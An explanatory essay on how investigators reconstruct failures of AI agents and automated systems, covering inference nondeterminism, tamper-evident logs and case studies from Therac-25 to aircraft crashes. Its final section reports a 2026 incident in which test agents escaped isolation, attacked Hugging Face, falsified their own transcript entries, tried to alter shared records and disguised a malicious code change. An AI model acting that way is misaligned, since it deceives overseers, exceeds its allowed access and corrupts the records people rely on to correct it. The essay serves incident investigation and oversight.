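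In practice, a model's answers to the same request can still vary at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

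The variation comes from rounding. A computer stores these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can affect the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- **From left to right:** 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 again gives 1,000.
- **The two 4s first:** 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

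The differences inside a real model are usually far smaller, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token then depends on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in models that write long reasoning traces, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

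The order of addition varies because a server processes several customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the batch's size affects how the server divides up the sums. The answer to Priya's request can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the random picks.

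Engineers can remove the effect by making the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix slows processing, though. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, even after some optimisation. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reported a system that takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes already built into two serving programs.

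The other approach is to run the server's software unmodified and record the conditions it runs under. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, obtained results identical to the last bit this way by fixing the type of chip, the software versions, the model's number format, the way the chips shared the work, and the batch size. The only exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of these conditions rarely change while a service is running. The batch size does change, but recording it adds only one whole number each time the model runs.

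This second approach suits a recorder because the service doesn't have to run slower every day for the sake of a rare investigation. But the investigator needs matching hardware, or a good imitation of it. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a small model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a way to get identical results for one major part of the calculation on three generations of chip.

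A company that rents a model over the internet controls very little of this. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes outputs as non-deterministic by default. OpenAI offers customers a seed and a "system fingerprint", a code for the server configuration, which it has said may change a few times a year. Microsoft warns that answers can still vary when both match. Some providers have also removed settings that a replay would rely on. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, so an investigator can't set it to zero. If the provider has retired the version, an outsider can't replay the run.

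If the model is still available, replays can be informative even when none reproduces the original word for word. Suppose the investigator of the wrong payment runs line 5 a hundred times as recorded, and the agent chooses the wrong account in 70 of them. With the missing note restored, it does so in 2 of a hundred. That would be good evidence that the note's absence mattered. Replays are much less useful for rare failures. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 runs, a hundred replays have only about a 10% chance of showing it.

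### How much to store

The text of an agent's run takes up very little space. As an illustration, a long run of 2 million tokens, at about 4 bytes per token, comes to 8 MB, roughly the size of a few photographs. Saving the model's internal calculations would be another matter. Suppose the model has 80 layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and that for every token each layer produces a vector, a list of 8,192 numbers that take up 2 bytes each:

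- **Per token:** 8,192 × 2 bytes × 80 layers = about 1.3 MB
- **For the whole run:** 1.3 MB × 2 million tokens = about 2.6 TB

That is more than 300,000 times as much data as the text, and it still leaves out many of the model's intermediate results. Few companies would store it for every task in case one goes wrong.

An event recorder may not need to store the model's internal vectors. If the provider keeps the exact model, the recorded tokens and the conditions that Cankaya lists, it should be able to recalculate the vectors later, and only for the run under investigation. One saved copy of the model would serve for every run on that version. Preserving old versions is therefore a much better use of storage than recording their internal activity, although someone has to require or persuade the provider to do it.

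### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect evidence in its *order of volatility*, starting with whatever will vanish soonest, such as the contents of a computer's working memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose an equivalent order for AI systems, from the most fleeting evidence to the most durable:

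1. The memory of the chips that run the model
2. The full input that the scaffold assembled for the model
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. The working memory of the computers that run the scaffold and the server software
5. Server logs
6. The document stores that the system searches
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its stored memory
8. The model's weights, the numerical settings that training produced
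9. The training data and its history

The first few items are usually gone before anyone notices a problem. New calculations may overwrite a chip's memory within a single request, and the assembled input normally disappears when the request ends. When Harlow calls about its invoice, line 5 exists only because a recorder was running two weeks earlier and nobody has deleted its log since.

The durable evidence at the bottom of the list usually stays with the provider. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the "volatility reachability inversion", in which the evidence that could best explain a failure is often the hardest to reach for the people first affected. In their invented example, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has its prompts, documents and tool records. The provider can examine the model,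 and links the behaviour to corrupted training examples. The regulator has only transcripts and reported version numbers, and learns that the provider has already updated the model.

That last detail suggests a problem with the list's order. The weights are eighth because they are stable for whoever holds them, but the model became unavailable to the regulator before the logs did. On the first day, before working through the rest of the list, an outside investigator should probably ask the provider to preserve the exact version of the model.

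Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an agent's behaviour and the model version, settings, documents and serving conditions that produced it. This would prove which model had acted but wouldn't preserve that model for replay. Their proposals are a starting point, and they have not yet evaluated the investigation procedure on a collection of real cases.

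### Protecting the log from later changes

A *hash chain* makes deliberate changes much harder to hide than the checksum in the draft robot standard does. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short value. Changing a single character of the data changes the value, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to construct different data with the same value. The recorder computes a hash for each entry, r(i), from the entry itself and the hash before it:

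h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Suppose someone at Priya's company later edits line 8 to say that Tom's screen did show the account number. The stored hash h(8) no longer matches the entry. If they replace h(8), h(9) no longer matches, because the recorder computed it from the old h(8). They could still recompute every hash from line 8 onwards, or cut off the end of the log and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. To guard against this, the company has to regularly deposit the latest hash with someone outside its control, so that investigators can check the log against it.

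Investigators routinely use editable documents and fallible memories and check them against each other, so *NovaFabric* (2026), another paper on the same recorder, overstates the case when it says that "a log anyone can edit is not evidence". But a hash chain does spare investigators a long argument about whether somebody changed the log after the accident.

A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log, but not that an entry was false when it was recorded. In the experiments behind *Replayable Financial Agents*, the logs for Claude models recorded a temperature of zero, but the software had never sent that setting to the provider. Khatchadourian discovered the discrepancy and treated those runs as using the provider's default.

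Missing entries are just as hard to spot. In September 2026, Khatchadourian copied the records of 48 agent runs, deleting the first tool call from some copies and every call from others. The damaged records passed a format check, and repeated runs of the same case still matched perfectly. Checking for tools that the task required exposed the deletions in only 24 of the 48 runs, because the others hadn't required any tools. Comparing the damaged records with a second record, made by the software that ran the tools, exposed the deletions in all 48. But the two records came from the same process, so a fault that affected both would have gone unnoticed.

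A more independent second record is often available outside the company. For the wrong payment, the bank keeps its own record of every transfer, which the agent's software can't alter. Comparing that record with the log would reveal a payment missing from the log, but not that the scaffold had cut off the note, because only the company's own recorder could have captured that.

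## Can investigators find the cause of a failure without a recorder?

In 2017 Winfield wrote that nobody could properly investigate a robot accident without a recorder. Past investigations can test three separate claims about this:

- Investigators can't find the cause of any failure without a record of it.
- They need a record to reconstruct the sequence of an event that they can't repeat.
- A record is enough to establish the cause.

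The 2020 paper by Winfield and colleagues contains evidence against the broadest claim, that every inquiry needs a record. It cites a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006, long before anyone proposed an ethical black box. Typically, the robot moved when the worker didn't expect it to. Many of the accidents happened while someone was dealing with a fault, and inadequate safeguarding was a significant cause. A factory can respond by fitting better guards, even if nobody knows why a particular robot moved.

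Those accidents were relatively easy to study because people had seen the robots move. A software fault is harder to investigate without a recorder because it can leave nothing to see.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and regulators' files.

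The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the equipment that produced and shaped the X-rays absorbed so much of its energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron position, the patient would receive a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware circuits to prevent this, but AECL relied largely on software in the Therac-25.

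The first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, left no printed record of the treatment because the machine's printout feature was off. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the beam could have failed to spread out properly, and its engineers replied that this was impossible.

After the second Therac-25 accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL couldn't reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that signalled the turntable's position to the computer, so it simulated the errors a bad switch would cause and found some weaknesses in the design. It fixed these and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Yet it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration that it could not "be firm on the exact cause of the accident". Leveson and Turner think the software was probably responsible.

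In Yakima, Washington, a patient developed red stripes on her hip. The staff suspected the slotted trays used in her treatment, but had already thrown them away. They also X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL sent a letter with two pages of technical reasons why its machine couldn't have caused the injury, and the hospital attributed the injury to "cause unknown".

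The breakthrough came in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals didn't explain. The display also showed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations suggested that the patient, who had been prescribed 180 rads, had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later.

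Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54, and AECL suggested that the patient had suffered an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital returned the machine to service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while treating another patient and saw the same message. That patient died three weeks after his treatment.

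The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, immediately took the machine out of service. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and after much effort the two of them reproduced Malfunction 54. They found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to produce it at will. An AECL engineer who called the next day couldn't reproduce the fault until Hager told him to work faster.

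The software began setting up the beam when the operator appeared to have finished entering the prescription, and the magnets took about eight seconds to set. If she changed the mode from X-ray to electron during that time, one part of the program moved the turntable to its electron position, but another part had already read the old entry and left the beam at X-ray strength. The software did not check that the turntable position and beam strength matched.

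The Therac-25 investigation is a clear counterexample to the claim that every inquiry needs a record. But it depended on a second accident, an operator with an excellent memory and a physicist, Hager, who was determined to find the answer. The machine had overdosed five people by the time he reproduced the fault.

A log of each key press and its time would probably have helped AECL's engineers repeat the edit after the first accident in Tyler, before the second patient came in. But a log of the dose readings would have misled them, because the radiation had overwhelmed the dose sensors and the machine reported a large overdose as a large underdose. A log also wouldn't have made AECL more open. According to Hager, the company told him after the first Tyler accident that it knew of no other overdoses, although it had already investigated the one in Hamilton.

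Hager's work explained how an overdose could happen, but re-enacting the fault couldn't replace a measurement of the dose at the time. When different clinics simulated the fault, the doses varied enormously from machine to machine, and Leveson and Turner concluded that nobody could determine exactly how much radiation each patient had received.

Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, found the same software fault in a Therac-20 in a different way. His centre used the machine for teaching, and he noticed that it blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students arrived, then worked normally for months. New students made more mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger experimented and found that certain sequences of edits coincided with the blown fuses. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20's hardware stopped the beam from turning on.

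The comparison between the two models also shows why a perfect log of the Tyler accidents would not have been enough to establish their cause. The log could have revealed the editing fault, but not that AECL had left out the hardware protection that made the same fault harmless in the older machine.

### How many attempts does it take to reproduce a fault?

Suppose that a fault has a probability *p* of appearing each time someone runs a system, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that a single run doesn't show it is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* runs in a row all fail to show it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. So the chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

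1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs on average, *p* is 0.0001:

| Number of runs | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

An investigator who runs the system 10,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing a fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs. Running it 30,000 times would lower that chance to about 5%, and would take almost three weeks of nonstop testing at a minute per run. Software investigators can often run many copies at once, but that isn't possible with a single damaged robot or a machine that hospital staff have to operate by hand.

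The same formula shows that a short series of successful tests is weak evidence that a fault is absent. A fault that occurs on average once in 100 runs has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 runs. As a rule of thumb, *n* runs without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that occur in more than about 3 in *n* runs.

Even this assumes that the tests recreate the conditions that cause the failure. AECL's engineers could have tested the Therac-25 for a year without seeing Malfunction 54 if they had never edited a prescription quickly. At their typing speed, *p* was zero, so the formula gives zero for any *n*. Once Hager had learned to type fast enough, *p* was close to one.

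A record can save the most work here. If an investigator could learn from a log which conditions to recreate, and this raised *p* from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, five attempts would give a 97% chance of seeing the fault. In a replay of an AI model, the recorded input serves the same purpose as the operator's memory did in Tyler.

Reproducing a failure doesn't prove that it happened the same way the first time. In Hamilton, AECL showed that a bad switch could confuse the computer about the turntable's position, and then treated the switch as the likely cause. An investigator also needs evidence that the test conditions were present in the original accident. The operator in Tyler could provide that evidence, but people can rarely remember what happened inside a machine over a few seconds.

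### A detailed log: the Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Uber gave the NTSB data from the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads, along with a playback of what the sensors had registered. The investigators used them to build this timeline:

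| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still, then moving along the next lane |
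| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as an object that had just appeared, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

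The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. Uber expected the operator to step in, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. By the end of the delay, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. It wasn't designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

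Investigators probably could not have established this sequence without the log. Examining the brakes and measuring the damage would not have shown whether the system failed to detect Herzberg or detected her and predicted the wrong path. They could not have discovered the sequence by repeating the drive either. Uber's test cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times, and a rerun with a dummy pedestrian might have produced a different series of classifications.

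An ordinary event data recorder would have been little help. The impact didn't set off the airbags, and the car slowed by only about 3 km/h between the last logged speed before the impact and 0.7 seconds after it, well below the US trigger for saving a record. Volvo's own control modules did save between 8 and 15 seconds of data, and the NTSB found this data consistent with Uber's records of the car's motion. But only Uber's system recorded the changing classifications.

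The log also let Volvo test what would have happened if its emergency braking had been left on. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo used the car's recorded position and speed to simulate the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Both companies had a stake in their results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But without the log, neither company would have had an accurate sequence of events to test its system on.

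Other records showed what the operator was doing. A camera inside the car showed that she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in roughly the last three minutes. The camera couldn't show what she was looking at because her phone was out of view, but her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme.

Another camera's video of the road ahead could easily have misled the investigation, because NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than the video suggested. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the collision, so even an attentive driver would seem to have had almost no chance. The Board concluded instead that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

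The crash log couldn't show why Uber had put the operator in that position. Less than five months earlier, the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had recordings it could have used to check whether operators were paying attention, but it rarely did so. The NTSB found that an inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash. To reach that finding, investigators had to examine how the company trained and supervised people as well as what its software had logged.

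### Depending on the manufacturer: the Tesla crash in Williston

Two years before the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a lorry turning left across the road near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It could steer and control speed, but the driver was supposed to watch the road throughout.

The car had no event data recorder, and the law didn't require one. But it stored many of its readings on a memory card, normally for the vehicle's lifetime. Tesla supplied the NTSB with data on 53 variables and 42 types of error message, covering the 42 hours before the crash. The investigators' main problem was that no commercially available tool could read the card, so they had to rely on Tesla to retrieve the data and explain what it meant.

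In some ways, this record was more useful than a standard EDR would have been. The car hit the trailer without setting off its airbags, left the road, and about 8.4 seconds later hit a utility pole, which set them off. An EDR triggered only by the pole collision would have saved five seconds of pre-crash data, starting more than three seconds after the car hit the trailer. The card's long history also helped because the investigation started late. The NTSB learned the circumstances only when NHTSA opened an inquiry on 28 June 2016, more than seven weeks after the crash.

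The data showed that Autopilot had been active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During that time, the system detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. It displayed seven visual warnings and followed six of them with a chime. The driver last adjusted the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the collision, when he set the cruising speed to 119 km/h, and neither he nor the car braked.

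The car had no record of detecting the lorry, but it might have detected it without recording it. The images on the card came from an earlier, unrelated event. The NTSB also had the results of NHTSA's test-track experiments, in which neither the Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. Carmakers had also told NHTSA that they had not designed their emergency braking systems for such collisions. The NTSB concluded that the car's systems had not identified the lorry and were not designed to.

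Here the investigators used tests to make up for a gap in the record. They could repeat the part of the accident that mattered, the meeting between a Tesla and a crossing vehicle, though not the whole crash.

The investigators also used evidence that did not come from Tesla. A motorist behind the lorry had seen both vehicles and said that nothing blocked the view between them. Marks on the trailer showed where the car had hit it, and measurements of the road confirmed that either driver could have seen the other in time. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for so long.

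The investigators could not find out why the driver wasn't paying attention. No camera was pointed at him, and his phone and one of his laptops were too badly damaged for them to tell whether he had been using either. In Tempe, investigators had answered the same question using a camera and phone records.

The Board said that investigators could not tell from the 15 standard EDR elements even who or what was controlling an automated vehicle when it crashed. It asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand how a vehicle's automated systems behave in a crash, including whether the system or the driver was in control, and how often and for how long each acted. It asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles, and to make sure that at least its own regulators and NTSB investigators could readily obtain the data. It also wanted manufacturers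 to report, in a standard format, crashes, incidents and distance driven with these systems on.

The NTSB found a probable cause in the Williston investigation, so the case doesn't show that investigators need a recorder of their own design. But the NTSB needed Tesla's help to analyse the data and to check Tesla's reading of it, so its account of what Autopilot did rested partly on the company whose product it was investigating.

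### Scattered records: the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered on the same day. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and that the market briefly lost $1 trillion. Investigators couldn't recreate the afternoon's trading, because thousands of people and programs had been reacting to one another's orders, often in a fraction of a second.

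There was no single recorder, but every exchange had its own trading records. Staff from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) combined these records and interviewed people in the market. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC analysed data on more than 19 billion traded shares and the best buying and selling prices for over 7,800 securities, for every millisecond of the day.

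The agencies traced the start of the crash to an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures based on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used an algorithm that set its rate of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If frantic trading then raised the volume to 60,000, it would try to sell 5,400, however far the price had fallen.

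The joint report describes two shortages of buyers, one for the E-mini and another for individual shares. An investigator with only the algorithm's log would have found that the algorithm had followed its rule correctly. The agencies had to compare its orders with everyone else's to see why this was disastrous.

Combining the records was slow. The agencies published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash (CFTC, 2010), but final findings only on 30 September, almost five months after it, according to the dates in CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The SEC explained that each market used its own audit trail, with different requirements, so regulators had to obtain and merge large amounts of incompatible data. In *A Step in the Right Direction*, an opinion piece in the trade press, Thomases describes dozens of regulators working for four months with data that were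 sometimes inaccurate or inaccessible.

On 26 May 2010, while the investigation was still under way, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail covering all the markets. The final rule (SEC, 2012) required a central repository that could link every step of an order, from its origin through any changes to its cancellation or execution, and identify the customer behind it. The SEC had originally wanted the data in real time but settled for 8 a.m. on the next trading day, which is soon enough for an investigation but too late to stop a crash in progress.

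The flash crash supports the claim that investigators need records to reconstruct an event they can't repeat, but those records don't have to come from a purpose-built recorder. Exchanges kept theirs to run and police their markets, and investigators with enough time and staff could use them to reconstruct the crash. An AI agent that uses several companies' services may also leave traces in several sets of logs. If the logs' clocks and labels don't match, investigators will face the same tedious job of reconciling them.

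### What aircraft investigations add

Investigators explained even the crashes that inspired David Warren's flight recorder before his invention was in use. After the Comet disasters of 1954, British investigators recovered wreckage from the seabed off Italy. Engineers at Farnborough put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin eventually split open, which pointed to metal fatigue, and the wreckage showed signs of the same kind of failure.

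Investigators can identify metal fatigue without a recorder because it leaves marks and happens again under the same stresses, but a crew's decisions in an emergency do neither. On 29 December 2024, Jeju Air flight 2216 landed on its belly at Muan in South Korea, ran off the end of the runway and hit a concrete structure, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. Both its flight data recorder and its cockpit voice recorder had stopped about four minutes before the impact.

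South Korean investigators said in their preliminary report of January 2025 that they had found the feathers and blood of Baikal teals, a kind of duck, in both engines. They could therefore identify the birds the aircraft had hit, even though the recorders had stopped. They could also use airport video and radio calls to study the landing. But this evidence cannot fully replace four minutes of cockpit conversation and instrument readings from while the pilots were deciding what to do. Investigators may still establish much of the cause, but they can fill the gaps in the sequence only by inference.

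The recorders on Air India Flight 171 kept working, but they did not establish why the fuel to its engines was cut off. The plane crashed within a minute of taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people, including 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report a month later. According to the flight data, the fuel control switches for the two engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart, just after take-off, and the engines lost power. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he didn't.

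The record therefore shows why the engines lost thrust, and when, to the second. But the preliminary report didn't establish who or what moved the switches, or why. A deliberate act, a slip and a mechanical or electrical fault would each need a different remedy, and investigators have to look for evidence of them outside the record, in the switches, the aircraft's maintenance history and the crew's backgrounds.

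This is strong evidence that a record is not always enough to establish the cause. A cockpit camera might have shown whether someone moved the switches, and who, but it could not have recorded why.

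## What did the investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face attack show about AI records?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can attack software, and OpenAI ran it without some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. The agents reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

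Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had the reasoning trace that each agent had written as it worked, a kind of evidence that no cockpit recorder provides.

### Using one record to test another

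The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning trace. They also had 1.2 million entries from the software service that the agents used as a message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files. Pieced together, the entries formed more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators didn't have all the records at first. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like that finds only the kinds of activity the searcher already knows about. The full message board arrived late on the last day, and the investigators told OpenAI they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

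On the second visit, the investigators used the message board to measure what was missing. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts by a simple text search for the message board's address. The investigators repeated the test with a new sample of 100 messages and found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages, and the likely source of six more.

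| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then 285 | Not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% of messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% of message-board activity |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample alone doesn't quite support that claim, since one miss in 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of almost 5%. Coverage was still far better than on the second visit. Without the message board, the investigators would have had little chance of discovering that the 285 transcripts left out most of the activity.

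Most of the final transcripts still had small gaps. Some lost material when OpenAI's system reset an agent's environment, and others seemed to stop early.

About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified. The investigators found small tests that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsifications. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. This appears to conflict with the investigators' finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave them.

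The message board record was similarly uncertain. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board, and OpenAI copied it the next day. The investigators found attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. They thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the copy, but could not be sure because they had no transcripts from 19 July.

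A recorder for agents therefore needs to send each entry, as it is made, to storage the agents can't reach. That would protect old entries, but an agent could still give the recorder a false one, and even a hash chain wouldn't reveal it. To prevent this, software outside the agent's environment has to record which commands actually ran.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct the missing times. This was a serious gap because hundreds of agents were copying one another's ideas, and tracing an idea to its source requires knowing which agent had it first.

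The investigators looked for points where an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They then estimated the times in between by counting steps, assuming that each step took equally long. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:20 at step 140. The investigators would allow 30 seconds per step and put step 110 at 14:05. But if one of the first ten steps took 15 minutes, step 110 would have happened at about 14:16.

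The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The known times tend to come in clusters, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the method is over long stretches without any.

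OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. The investigators thought they already had the times for ten of them, and those were right to within a few seconds. They had estimated the other ten, and those were right to within a few minutes. This suggests that the typical estimate was reliable, but ten are too few to reveal rare large errors.

These estimates were precise enough to show the day, and usually the hour, of each breakthrough the agents made. Investigators can't use them to tell which of two agents acted first if the actions were half a minute apart. They wouldn't have needed to build the method if each action had been recorded with its time, which would have taken a few bytes per action.

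### More evidence than anyone could read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If 1,300 transcripts had 2 million tokens each, they would contain about 2 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them all once. The same text would take up only about 10 gigabytes, so such records are much easier to store than to use.

The investigators gave most of the reading to AI analysts, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some of which directed many others. The analysts searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as an agent deceiving people or helping other agents with no benefit to its own task, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. This was too much for the investigators to read, and for several of the twelve searches they didn't have time to take in much of the results.

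The investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit for its models from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At the higher rate, software could go through the 1,300 transcripts in the illustration once in under seven minutes. A university or a small regulator could hardly afford this much computing, and these investigators relied on the company whose agents they were investigating to provide it.

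The AI analysts made mistakes that took time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries, which the investigators found only on their third visit.

Other errors were matters of judgement. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that reviewed the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they worried that this had made their own impressions too charitable.

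GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no case of it lying to them, but weren't confident they would have caught one. Checking a sample of its work with a model from another developer might have reduced this risk, though two models can share blind spots. The investigators thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have done the work by hand in six days.

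Safety filters caused a further problem, because evidence of a cyberattack looks much like a request for help with one. OpenAI had to give the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cybersecurity filters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports that the commercial models the company tried first refused to process the attack data. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords in the data from leaving the company. Organisations that expect to investigate AI incidents should arrange access to a suitable model beforehand.

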